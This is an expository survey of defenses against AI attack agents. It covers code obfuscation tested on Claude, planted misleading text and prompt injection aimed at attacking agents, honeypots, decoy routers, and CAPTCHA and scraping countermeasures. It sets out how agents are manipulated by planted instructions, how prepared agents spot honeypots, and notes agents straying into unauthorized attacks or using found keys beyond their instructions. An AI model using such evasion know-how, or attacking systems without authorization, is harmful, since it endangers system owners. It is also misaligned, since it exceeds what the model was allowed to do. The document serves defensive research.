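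In Erdem's results, the models' first successful exploit came after about 15 to 30 seconds. If an agent needed that long for each step, the formula from *MTD-Playground* would give it no chance against changes every 10 seconds and at most a 50% chance against changes every 30 seconds. However, an agent can write a script that scans and then attacks without stopping to reason in between, which reduces the delay between the two to little more than the time messages take to cross the network.

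Outdated information might cause more trouble for an agent than for a script. After a server's address has changed four times, the agent's context window could contain all five addresses. The agent might try an old one, or conclude that there are five servers. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by giving the same agent the same task on a static network and on networks that change at different intervals.

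AI could also make these defenses easier to run. *Rising From the Ashes* proposes agents that analyze a system, produce many variants of its software and schedule the changes. Speed may be a problem here too. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey on Agentic Security* that defensive agents often need human approval, while offensive agents work more independently. An agent that makes a change every 10 seconds cannot wait for a person to approve each one, so it would need advance approval for a whole schedule.

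### A page that moves in plain sight

A bloated web page or a manual in Thai has no secret position to guess, so N is 1 in the guessing formula. Rewriting the manual every night would hide nothing from an agent that can read the new version, and technicians would have trouble finding what they need in it.

A website can move its buttons and change the labels in its code for every session. This would defeat a parser written for the old layout, so an attacker could no longer reuse one parser over many visits. But an agent can read the new page just as it read the old one, because the site still has to show its users where the login button is. In the experiment by Enomoto and colleagues, a compact outline of a page took about 7,000 tokens, which would cost about 1.4 cents at Claude Sonnet 5's price.

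Address space layout randomization and a rearranged web page differ in how legitimate users keep up with the changes. With randomization, the operating system gives the new memory locations to the program but not to the attacker. A rearranged page gives every visitor the same information. The defender could restrict the page to logged-in users, but then the login would provide the protection.

A changing layout might still make an agent press the wrong button if the buttons move after the agent plans its action but before it clicks. Shahriar and colleagues point out that agents that operate graphical interfaces plan from a snapshot of the screen and then act without confirming that a button still does what its label suggested. A harness could reduce this risk by checking the screen again just before each click. The owner of a ventilation controller also has good reason to prevent wrong presses,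 whether by a technician or an intruder.

Changing a system is more likely to help against knowledge that an agent brings from an earlier visit. In Forescout's experiment, Claude's notes from failed sessions helped it the next time, but such notes are less useful if the system has changed. An organization could rename its machines every month so that an intruder's notes go out of date. But the technicians would have to relearn the names too, and they would probably keep an up-to-date list where the intruder could find it.

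The six-digit login codes that many people get from a phone app are secret, unlike the layout of a web page, and usually change every 30 seconds. The app can calculate each new code because it shares a longer secret with the login system. An agent that finds an old code in a log file can't use it. If the system allows five guesses per code, an agent that can only guess would need about 69 days on average, or half that for a fixed code at the same guessing rate. Most of the protection against guessing therefore comes from the limit on attempts, while changing the code mainly protects against stolen codes. Guessing would also produce about a million failed logins for the defender to notice, whereas an agent that rereads a rearranged page looks much like any other visitor.

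## What happens when defenders add obstacles aimed at AI agents?

The owner of the ventilation controller could leave a false maintenance note on the building's file server, giving the address and password of a decoy controller. An intruding agent has to read the note and try the login, which adds a little work to the attack. The agent may also attack the decoy instead of the real controller (misdirection). If the owner puts an alarm on the false password, a login attempt can reveal the agent (detection).

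Each of these effects needs its own measure. The work factor measures how much effort an attack takes. Misdirection works if fewer attacks reach the real controller, and detection works if the alarm goes off for most intruders and few technicians. Studies often combine the three in a single success rate, which can hide a bad outcome, such as an agent that attacks the decoy, sets off the alarm and still takes over the real controller a minute later.

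Results may also depend on the attacker. An agent may do better if it has been warned about deception, if its builder has adapted the harness to the defense, or if it runs on a newer model.

### Making a program expensive to understand

In *The Cost of Understanding*, Elastic Security Labs describes an experiment on code obfuscation that it ran in April 2026. The researchers wrote a small program that accepts a single password and used an obfuscator called Tigress to make 21 disguised versions that behave the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the password by studying each version's code with a professional analysis tool, without running the program. A second instance of the model supervised the work and stopped attempts that seemed stuck.

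| Disguise | Solved | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 | $0.43 |
| One technique | 4 of 6 | $0.47 to $6.00 |
| Two techniques | 3 of 6 | $1.08 to $3.85 |
| Heavier combinations | 0 of 7 | – |

Two more versions hung during the test and gave no result.

The researchers then took six of the disguises that Claude had solved and applied them again at their most aggressive settings. Claude solved all six. The largest increase in cost was from $1.47 to $6.60, with the time rising from 8 to 35 minutes. The cost of solving one version fell from $6.00 to $5.07, which suggests how much the results vary by chance. Elastic ran each version only once.

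The failures are harder to interpret, because most ended when the supervising model gave up after spending $2 to $6 on an attempt. Elastic thinks Claude might have solved some of the harder versions with a larger budget and some guidance. The heavier combinations raised the work factor, but the test can't show by how much because the attempts stopped before any succeeded.

An extra $5 or even $50 would hardly deter someone who could reuse the result against many controllers, but it would be a serious obstacle for someone who has to pay it for each of thousands of different programs. Elastic has this problem because it analyzes malware, and malware authors use obfuscation too.

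#### Who made the last move

The researchers also had Claude write new obfuscators meant to defeat Claude. After each test, they read the attacking model's reasoning, found what had helped it and closed that route.

One obfuscator scattered the password check across 20 of 3,000 similar-looking functions. Claude solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, because all the functions shared a pattern it could find with a single search. The next version varied the pattern and added more decoys, and Claude failed after about 46 minutes and $8.83. Another obfuscator hid the check inside a well-known encryption library. Claude recovered the password from every version before the seventh, but failed on the seventh even when it was told in the prompt that something was hidden in the library. Elastic is sure that a skilled person under the same restrictions would have found it within five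 minutes.

In both cases, the researchers could change the obfuscator after seeing how Claude had beaten it, but they did not then change Claude's harness in response or try a newer model. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can quickly build an obstacle against one particular agent, but it provides much less evidence about how long the obstacle would last.

A third obfuscator wrapped the program in 100,000 layers of encryption. The program unwraps itself in about 55 milliseconds, but Claude couldn't run it and spent almost $10 trying to reproduce the process in its own code. Elastic Security Labs calls this a short-term advantage that will weaken as agents gain tools for running programs. An attacker who owns the same model of controller may already be able to run its firmware.

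### False leads and endless folders

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) planted misleading text where an attacking agent was likely to read it. Their "cloaks" hide or distort information. For example, an invisible character in a file name can lead a model to misspell the name, and a false log entry can lead it to treat an old flaw as fixed. Their "honey" is bait that reveals the agent's presence, and their "traps" keep the agent busy with circular references, huge files or long lists of false leads.

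Some traps mainly slow an agent down. In one test, the attack framework PentestGPT listed more than 2,000 files and kept the whole list in its history, which made every later step about 60 times slower. In another, it found a folder with a promising name that contained 250 more folders nested one inside another, and it consistently followed them to the bottom in 20 trials. A current harness that trims long results and summarizes the agent's history should avoid much of the first delay, but trimming does not stop an agent from following a bad lead.

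False leads can also distract an agent from a good one. The researchers gave PentestGPT a task list that included working login details, then added irrelevant tasks. At first it always chose the right task, but after about 60 additions, or 10,000 tokens, it did so only around 20% of the time. The list would have fitted easily into any of the models' context windows.

#### What counted as a success

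The main test of individual techniques covered 4,233 pieces of planted material, three attack frameworks and four models from 2024. Averaged over all techniques, the defense succeeded between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. However, techniques that relied on false information counted as successful once the agent copied the information into its notes, as judged by another language model. An agent can write down a false lead and never follow it, so these figures do not measure how many attacks would fail.

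In one test, PentestGPT, using GPT-4o, attacked each of 11 practice machines three times without a defense and three times with ten planted texts as the defense. It gained initial access in 14 of the 33 attempts without the defense and in none of the 33 with it.

On the seven machines that the agent had broken into when they were undefended, planted texts cut initial break-ins from 14 of 21 attempts to none. This is a large effect, and a better measure of the benefit than the 100% success rate on 11 machines that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report, because the agent never broke into the other four even without the defence. The result comes from tests of one framework and one model, using texts that the researchers had chosen from their most effective combinations.

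#### Preparing the agent for deception

The same study then gave the attacker several ways to prepare. These are the results for GPT-4o, including how often the agent rejected harmless information:

| Attacker's preparation | Planted texts that worked | Harmless texts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | – |
| Relevant excerpts from the paper | 78% | 9% |
| Examples of similar planted texts | 74% | 8% |
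| Several detectors voting | 14% | 25% |
| Extra training on examples | 11% | 49% |
| Standing instructions to avoid the defenses | 1% | 94% |

The obvious countermeasures made GPT-4o so suspicious that it rejected much of what it needed for the attack. The researchers conclude that no preparation worked well, but results from the other models complicate that conclusion. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received excerpts from the paper, the planted texts worked only 49% of the time, and it rejected 8% of harmless texts. A stronger model may gain more from a warning than GPT-4o did.

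Even a low success rate per text can add up. If each planted text independently stops the agent with probability d, the chance that at least one of k texts stops it is

1 − (1 − d)^k

With the voting detectors, d is about 0.14, so ten texts would stop the agent 78% of the time. This assumes that a single success ends the attack and that the texts work independently, but an agent that recognizes one planted text may be more likely to recognize others written by the same software.

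Attackers can also improve their odds by rerunning the agent. If ten texts stop 78% of runs, an attacker who starts the agent ten times has about a 91% chance that at least one run avoids them all, provided the runs are independent. The attacker must still find and exploit a real flaw. This kind of friction is therefore more useful if somebody notices the failed runs.

### Instructions planted for the attacker

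Prompt injection is text that an agent encounters as data but obeys as an instruction. Criminals use it to hijack other people's agents, and in late 2024 several researchers tried using it against attackers. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built Mantis, a system that placed such instructions in decoy services to make the attacking agent sabotage its own work. At about the same time, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues released an early version of their research as *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*.

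Mantis also had an active mode, which led the agent to compromise the attacker's machine. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that this can count as hacking back, so most defenders can't use it. The machine may also belong to an earlier victim of the same attacker.

Planted instructions seem to be losing their effect. According to *Say Shibboleth*, developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist them. Elastic hid some in its test programs, and none worked on Claude Opus 4.6. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had already found with older models that phrasing planted text as an instruction strengthened some techniques but weakened most, often because the model recognized an attempt to manipulate it. They expect ordinary false information to stay effective longer, since an agent can't do its job without relying on some of what it reads.

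*AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents* (2025) describes adding text to a web page that human visitors can't see, intended to trigger a model's own safety training and make a malicious agent refuse to continue. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested a related technique on GPT-4o. It worked 71% of the time when they phrased the text as an instruction and 33% when they didn't. Marking outside material with delimiters, a simple change to the harness, reduced the 71% to 44%.

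A criminal can also defeat obstacles meant to trigger a model's safety training by choosing a model with little of it. The approach may be more promising against a straying agent, whose builder has no reason to remove that training. In Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A visible, truthful notice about who may use the ventilation controller might have a similar effect.

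### Taking the bait and the real target

A decoy can be useful by revealing an attacker, even if it doesn't block them. A honeypot is a fake system that no legitimate user has a reason to visit, and a honeytoken is a fake password or document that sets off an alarm when someone uses it.

In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton tested whether models take such bait. Their employer, Horizon3.ai, sells security testing and summarizes the study in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). The researchers gave 21 models 174 short pieces of material that an attacker might see, such as file listings and web requests. Some lines were harmless, some contained real weaknesses and some were bait, and the models marked the lines they would attack. Each model judged each piece three times, for a total of 10,962 decisions. The researchers compared these with answers that 47 human security testers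 had given in an earlier experiment.

The models fell for 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for the human testers, but they also identified more of the real weaknesses (77.6% against 44%). Deception reduced the human testers' attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but had no statistically significant effect on the models' attacks. The traps were therefore much better at detecting the models than at diverting them from real weaknesses.

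*Hacking the Hackers* emphasizes that models often suspected a trap and attacked it anyway. When a model expressed suspicion in its reasoning, it still fell for a trap 73% of the time. But the quoted examples only partly support this. Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as decoys, then attacked a different planted line that it had not suspected. Claude Opus 4.8 thought nothing in its material looked like deliberate bait. Of the three models quoted by name, only Claude Opus 4.7 considered that its target might be a honeypot and chose it anyway.

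The questionnaire also didn't penalize a model for marking a line despite finding it suspicious, whereas an intruder that uses a false password may lose its access. Models told to avoid detection might choose differently.

According to the white paper, more capable models are no better at resisting traps. Across all 21 models, how often a model recognized traps was almost unrelated to how often it fell for them. But in two model families, newer versions fell for traps less often. The rate dropped from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. These models were still about twice as likely as the people to fall for a trap, but defenders shouldn't assume that the gap will last.

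#### When the attacker knows what a decoy looks like

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested how much better agents recognize honeypots when they are prepared for them. They ran three open-weight models on 11 small network layouts, repeated 12 times. One group of agents received only the raw results of their scans. The other also received known signs of common honeypot programs and a rule for interpreting them. Both groups used the same models and tools on the same targets.

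The unprepared agents identified 19% of the honeypots and the prepared ones 97%. For decoys that imitated industrial equipment, the rate rose from 11% to 97%. The prepared agents mistook the one real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time, so they avoided the extreme suspicion that had hampered GPT-4o.

The agents received specific telltale signs that researchers had already published for these widely used honeypot programs, not just a general warning to be careful. The list of signs is also a workaround that can be reused. A decoy that a building's owner makes from a real spare controller would have no published signs, though it could have flaws of its own.

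An attacker's agent must avoid a honeypot as well as recognize it. Cordeiro and colleagues measured whether agents labeled honeypots correctly, but the questionnaire results suggest that an agent may still interact with a system it suspects is a honeypot.

### A trap compared with a repair

Most of these studies compare a deceptive defense with no defense at all. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, added the comparison that a system's owner needs most, which is simply fixing the weakness. The target was a mock data service with a debugging page that leaked a working key. A small model with 4 billion parameters tried to steal the records in 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions:

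| Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a false key with an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak provided all the measurable protection. The false key stopped no additional thefts, but it identified the attacker in 19 sessions and let the system block any further requests. Blocking them could matter if the attacker was about to look for another weakness.

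The sample is small, so even zero thefts in 20 sessions is compatible with a true theft rate of up to 16%. The model also already had the location of the debugging page, so the test did not measure whether it would have found the bait by itself. A larger model might have detected the trap or found another way in.

In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the leak open and placed decoys beside it. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them, found the real key and exported the records in six requests. This happened in only one session with each of two kinds of decoy, but it makes sense, because an agent that already has a working route doesn't need to explore others. The false maintenance note on the file server would be equally useless against an agent that finds the real password first.

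An alarm can also trigger a fast response. In a separate cloud test, an attacker that already held a valid key set off a decoy login, and the system refused its next request for data within about 0.3 seconds. Another user completed all 100 of its requests without interruption. Defenders rarely need to respond this quickly to human attackers, but an AI agent can do a lot in the minutes before a person reads an alert.

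Honeytokens can trap legitimate AI agents, although the usual argument for them is that no legitimate user will touch one. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but visited the debugging page, used the false key it found there instead and lost its access. The same trap could stop an agent that had strayed from its assigned task, which ordinary friction can't reliably do. But organizations that let agents work on their systems should expect false alarms. Ghifiardi recommends limited and reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block used in the experiments.

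### Letting the exploit work on a copy

Owners can't fix a weakness they don't know about. A decoy might still keep the agent busy, but the real target usually remains within reach. Two systems that protect the target only while the agent pursues the decoy had very different results. *AgentTrap* (2026) placed decoys beside the vulnerable part of a website and reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%. *AgentSnare* (2026) lured agents into a fake system that a language model adapted during the attack, and reported no real break-ins on 15 tasks with three attempts each.

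*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that takes the choice away from the agent. Before an attack, one instance of Claude Opus 4.8 reads a web application's code and lists up to ten places an attacker might target. Another instance uses the list to design decoy pages and false passwords. During the attack, a router, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, monitors each visitor's requests. It confirms a visitor as an attacker if they open a decoy page, use a false password or send one of the predicted places a request that looks like an attack.

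From then on, the router sends all of that visitor's new requests to a copy of the application. The copy runs on a separate network, with its own storage and a false secret. The router doesn't have to identify the flaw the agent will find or block the exploit. If the agent later develops a perfect exploit, it will take over the copy. In the ventilation system, the agent might change the speed of a simulated fan while the real one keeps running normally.

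Roh and colleagues tested this on 40 web applications with known serious flaws and 20 more that had not been used in the design. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that real intruders were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. In this test, ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defense | Real target compromised, with decoys and router | Exploit worked only on the copy |
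|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The last column is the best evidence that the defense worked by diverting attacks to the copy. If it had only confused ARTEX, the exploits would have failed on the copy too. Nine of ARTEX's 40 defended attempts in the first set produced no valid result, mostly because the agent had used a forbidden web tool, but none of the recorded attempts compromised the real target.

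The Opus 4.8 result is not fully independent, because the researchers developed the defense on the same tasks, using observations of the same attacker, and Opus 4.8 also planned the decoys. ARTEX and the 20 new tasks provide a fairer test, though with only one attempt per task under each condition.

#### How soon the router has to act

The defense depends on recognizing the attacker before the exploit reaches the real application. With ARTEX, the router typically needed five or six requests, or 20 to 27 seconds, to do this. In two of the 31 valid attempts on the first set of tasks, requests carrying attack code reached the real application before the router had confirmed the attacker, but they did no damage.

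The planning model's lists of predicted targets included the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 cases. When the lists missed it, the router still caught ARTEX because the agent first touched a decoy or attacked another listed target. In one case, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent page before it opened a decoy. The router has many chances to detect an attacker that probes widely, but it may have only one if the attacker already knows the flaw.

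All the attackers, including those facing no defense, had instructions to be skeptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, but nobody told them whether a honeypot was present or how to recognize one. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid attempts, while Opus 4.8 never did in 80. Yet in the Horizon3.ai questionnaire, Opus 4.8 fell for 73% of the traps. An agent can therefore touch bait often enough to set off an alarm without believing what it finds.

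The separation between the copy and the real application is a barrier, but the router's recognition of attackers is less robust. In the experiment, each attacker had its own connection, so the router did not have to identify which requests came from the same visitor. On the public internet, the router would treat an attacker who changed identity as a new visitor. Roh and colleagues did not test this case or an attacker that checks whether it is on a copy.

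They also did not test the simpler option of blocking a visitor as soon as the router confirms an attack, which might have protected the real applications just as well. But with the copy, the attacker may take longer to realize that the defender has noticed, which would delay any attempt to return under another identity and give the defender time to study the exploit.

Planning the decoys cost a little over $2 and took between 7 and 16 minutes per application, but the owner also has to run and maintain a second copy of everything. An automated visitor that browsed normally was never confirmed as an attacker in 117 runs, although it did not log in, search or upload files as real users do. The router never sends a visitor confirmed as an attacker back to the real application, so a technician confirmed by mistake could adjust the ventilation settings on the copy while the real ventilation stayed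 unchanged.

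## What have CAPTCHAs and anti-scraping measures shown about how friction ages?

Most defenses against AI agents are less than three years old, so there has been little time to see how they age. CAPTCHAs have a much longer history. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from bots, the programs that open accounts, post spam or copy pages in bulk. The first kind, from 1997, asked visitors to type distorted letters. Passing required no secret, so any person or program that could read the letters got through. CAPTCHAs are therefore deliberate friction, and website owners have been repairing and replacing them for almost thirty years.

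### From distorted letters to background scores

Each version of the CAPTCHA lasted until somebody wrote a program that could pass it. Most of the dates and accuracies below come from *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023).

| Test | Introduced | Programs that passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 1997 | 99.8% accuracy by 2014 |
| Labeling images | 2004 | 100% on the common types in 2010 |
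| Image grids in reCAPTCHA v2 | 2014 | 70.8% in 2016, 85% in 2020 |
| Checkbox in reCAPTCHA v2 | 2014 | 100% in 2016 |
| Background score in reCAPTCHA v3 | 2018 | 97% in 2019 |

Google's reCAPTCHA ran on more than 13 million websites in 2023. Goodfellow and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs, and it could also read reCAPTCHA's distorted text. Google had already started replacing letters with pictures in 2012, although Fritsch and colleagues had beaten the common image tests in 2010.

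Google's reCAPTCHA checkbox asks visitors to confirm that they are not robots, while Google scores what it can learn about their browser. In 2016, Sivakorn and colleagues found that the score depended mainly on tracking cookies, small files that record a browser's earlier visits. The researchers' programs collected these cookies too, and passed more than 50,000 checks a day from one internet address. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA replaced the checkbox with a score calculated in the background. Within a year, Akrout and colleagues had trained a program that earned high scores 97% of the time.

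The gap between a test's introduction and its published defeat shrank from 17 years to one, but these dates exaggerate the trend. Weaker text tests failed well before 2014, and the image grids used a kind of test that researchers had already beaten. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) points out that attackers could also pay people in "CAPTCHA farms" to solve the tests. Attackers have therefore always been able to pay to get past a CAPTCHA, and better software has lowered the price.

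### What agents can solve now

In May 2025, general-purpose agents were still poor at interactive puzzles, such as dragging a slider into place or clicking objects in order. On *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), the best agent scored 53.3 points below people. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that the agents solved only about 40% of the puzzles.

A year later, the results depended heavily on what the test checked. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models ten kinds of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, and five models read distorted text almost perfectly. The researchers then accepted a correct answer only if the model's clicks and drags were consistent with really solving the puzzle. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 45%, down from 71.3%.

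That drop may not last, because a little training can remove this kind of weakness. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 4,000 puzzles of 20 kinds. People solved 94.1% of them, three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, solved only 11.4%. After training on 12,000 similar puzzles, the small model solved 70.5%, slightly more than the best commercial model. Without this training, larger models from the same family did no better than the small one.

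Much of the small model's original trouble came from failing to submit answers and had little to do with vision. It scored 56.6% on the four kinds of puzzle that submit automatically, but at most 0.5% on the sixteen that require pressing a submit button, which it usually failed to do. Training raised the share of puzzles it submitted from 20.5% to 96.8%. A defender who had seen only its original overall score of 11.4% might have concluded that the puzzles were hard for machines.

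Neither experiment included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which did much better than their predecessors on Kelly and colleagues' visual questions. The scores for commercial models are therefore probably out of date.

Changing the puzzles regularly may not help for long either. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, simulated a year in which a CAPTCHA operator altered its images every month to fool a fast image-recognition program. In their experiments, such alterations could cut the program's accuracy from 83% to zero. But the solver also had a slower, more general model that the alterations did not fool, and the program recovered in every round by learning from that model's answers, though in one test its accuracy returned only to 65%. The operator changed only the images, and a new kind of puzzle might have taken longer to learn.

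### The cost to people

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published attacks:

| Test | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 seconds, 71–85% correct | 1.4 seconds, 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 seconds, 50–84% | Under 1 second, 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 seconds, 81% | 17.5 seconds, 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 seconds, 71–81% | 14.9 seconds, 98% |

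The comparison is rough because the bot figures come from different years and sometimes from different versions of a test. For distorted text, the human figure measures how often people agreed with one another, not how often they were right. Even so, by 2023 programs did at least as well as people on these tests.

In a separate group of 574 people who started a series of ten CAPTCHAs for a small payment, 30% gave up. Those who were given the CAPTCHAs while filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. A real customer faces one or two CAPTCHAs, not ten, so a shop would probably lose a smaller share of its customers.

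Students at a Californian university were faster, averaging 1.85 seconds for the checkbox and 10.4 seconds for images. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik measured these times over 13 months of real account sign-ups and password resets. They estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on the first two versions of reCAPTCHA. This total indicates only the rough scale, because it assumes a constant 100 million tests a day, a figure from 2010.

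Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues found that CAPTCHA solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, or 4.5 seconds over fifty years. Blind users can't do a visual test and have to rely on an audio version, if the site offers one. In an earlier experiment by Bursztein and colleagues, audio tests took an average of 28.4 seconds, compared with 9.8 for distorted text. The participants were paid online workers, not a sample of people who depend on audio, so the figures don't directly measure the burden on blind users. Someone who is both deaf and blind may be unable to use either version.

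The audio option gave bots another way in. In 2017, Bock and colleagues built a program that solved reCAPTCHA's audio tests in 5.42 seconds with 85% accuracy. A site owner who removes the audio version to stop such programs also shuts out blind visitors. Friction based on a human ability always excludes people who lack that ability, and some machines eventually acquire it.

### Charging for each visit

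Proof-of-work gates make every visitor's computer do a small calculation before it can load the page, without checking whether the visitor is human. A well-known example is Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso released in 2025 to protect websites from AI companies' scrapers, which are programs that automatically copy web pages, usually in large numbers.

Anubis uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of digits called a hash. Anubis sends the browser a piece of text, and the browser has to find a number that, when combined with the text, produces a hash starting with a set number of zeros. No shortcut is known, so the browser tries one number after another. Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so finding a hash with d leading zeros takes an average of 16^d attempts. The website can check the answer by computing a single hash.

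Finding a hash that starts with four zeros takes 65,536 attempts on average, or about 0.07 seconds on a computer that makes a million attempts per second. Requiring a fifth zero multiplies the work by 16 for everyone, and an old phone may take far longer than a scraper's server. A longer encryption key doesn't burden legitimate users in this way.

Suppose a gate charged the equivalent of $0.001 per page. A scraper copying ten million pages would pay $10,000. If each page is worth $0.0005 to the scraper, the collection is worth $5,000 and the scraper loses money. An intruder who reads fifty pages would pay 5 cents, which will not deter someone who expects to make $5,000 from the break-in. To remove the intruder's profit, the gate would have to charge $100 per page, and a technician would have to pay that too.

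In general, a visitor who reads n pages at a charge of c each, and expects to gain V in total, comes out ahead if

V > nc

For a scraper, V grows with the number of pages, so a per-page charge above the page's value makes scraping unprofitable at any scale. For an intruder, V may depend on a single page, while n stays small.

A real proof-of-work gate could hardly add even $0.001 to the cost of scraping a page. If renting a processor costs 4 cents an hour, $0.001 buys 90 seconds of computing, and few people would wait that long for a page. Anubis also gives the browser a cookie after a correct answer, which lets it skip the puzzle on later pages. If one answer were good for a thousand pages, the cost of scraping 10 million pages would fall from $10,000 to $10.

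Some of the protection may therefore come from the need to run the puzzle's JavaScript. A simple scraper downloads a page's code without running it, so it can't get past the gate however much computing power it has. Its owner can switch to a full browser, but in the *Semantics Delivery Network* experiment this increased the data processed about 24-fold. A large scraping business would notice that increase, while an intruding agent may already be using a browser.

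AI Labyrinth, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in March 2025, makes bots waste resources on useless pages. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores a site's rules, it can add hidden links to a series of AI-generated pages whose text is plausible but unrelated to the site. The crawler uses time, bandwidth and storage on these pages, and its owner may later have to separate them from the pages they wanted. Human visitors aren't affected because they can't see the links, and any visitor that follows them several pages deep is almost certainly a bot.

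A maze is suited to trapping a crawler that follows every link. An agent looking for the ventilation controller's remote-access setting has a reason to ignore unrelated pages, although some attacking agents have gone just as deep into planted folders. Even reading fifty pages of the maze would cost 20 cents, at 2,000 tokens per page and $2 per million tokens.

### Scrambling the page

Website owners can also change the code behind a page without changing how it looks. For years, ordinary differences between sites gave some similar protection, because a scraper needed a new parser for each one. In an experiment reported in *WebCloak*, by Li, Qiu and colleagues, five experts took an average of 31 minutes to write a scraper by hand. Five novices using language-model tools took about one and a half to four minutes, and their scrapers worked better.

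Li and colleagues found that scrapers built on language models usually simplify a page before the model reads it, relying on standard labels in the code, such as the one that marks an image. Their defense, WebCloak, replaces these labels with random ones for each visit and encrypts the image addresses. A script in the visitor's browser then restores the pictures. WebCloak also surrounds each image with hidden text intended to mislead a language model. In a test on 237 pages from 50 popular websites, three scrapers found between 54% and 63% of the images without WebCloak and none with it. The paper also gives a higher figure of 88.7% for unprotected pages, which comes from 27 pages on which the scrapers had done especially well.

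Scrambling the code of the whole page, an older defense that once worked, did much worse. On those 27 pages, it stopped a scraping script completely, but a scraper that let the page finish loading still found 95.3% of the images, exactly as many as before the scrambling.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers that could adapt. When they replaced the image label with the same unusual label everywhere, a language model worked out the pattern and wrote a script that recovered 52.3% of the images. When the label changed with every visit, the script recovered only 0.13%. Scrapers given a full explanation of the complete defense found at most 1.58%.

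This result is more favorable to changing layouts than the earlier comparison with a rearranged web page. But the scrapers had to extract exact image addresses from the code at low cost, while the pictures remained visible in the browser. An intruder who needs to read only one page can look at the screen. Li and colleagues accept that a determined expert could unscramble a single page, and they designed WebCloak against attackers who want to copy many pages cheaply.

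The defense also has drawbacks. Preparing the hidden text takes about three minutes per page. On the five pages tested in Chrome on a Mac, the main content appeared about 4.5 seconds later, although the delay was closer to one second on Windows. Most of the 35 people in a user study noticed no problem.

*Ghosts in the Markup*, by Brach, Petrik and colleagues, describes software that puts a random hidden letter after every real one and adds a hidden instruction for language models to translate the page into French. People see the normal text, but a scraper that reads the raw code also gets the hidden letters. The share of details that the scrapers extracted exactly fell from 89.4% to 0.6% for recipes, but only from 76.9% to 17.2% for personal profiles. The hidden instruction contributed little; used alone, it lowered the share for profiles only to 76.3%.

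The scrambled files were 1,773% larger on average. Flooding the page with random hidden text, which the researchers call content overload, increased the size by 6,593% and protected the profiles slightly better. These percentages exaggerate the growth because two of the three sets of test pages averaged less than 5 kilobytes. The largest pages grew from 53 to 185 kilobytes with scrambling and to 298 with content overload. The paper also puts the growth from scrambling at 12% to 18%, which contradicts its own measurements.

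Scrambling interfered with 8.2% of the page templates tested, and Brach and colleagues say it can disrupt accessibility features. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, also depend on a page's code making sense. Scrambling a manual to confuse agents may therefore make it harder for a blind technician to use.

### From puzzles to identity

When programs could read the distorted letters in CAPTCHAs, Google turned to pictures, which were still friction because a better program could get past them too. Google's checkbox and background score were a bigger change because they depend less on what visitors can do and more on evidence of who they are, such as browser history. Other sites now check the reputation of a visitor's IP address, the age of their account, or their phone number.

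These checks resemble identity checks, but many remain friction because they don't establish who the visitor is. A cookie shows only that a browser has been used before, and Sivakorn and colleagues could produce thousands of them. A phone number is harder to get in bulk, though Claude Mythos 5 opened its PyPI account without one. A login tied to a known employee is a barrier unless the attacker can steal the employee's credentials or persuade someone to reset them.

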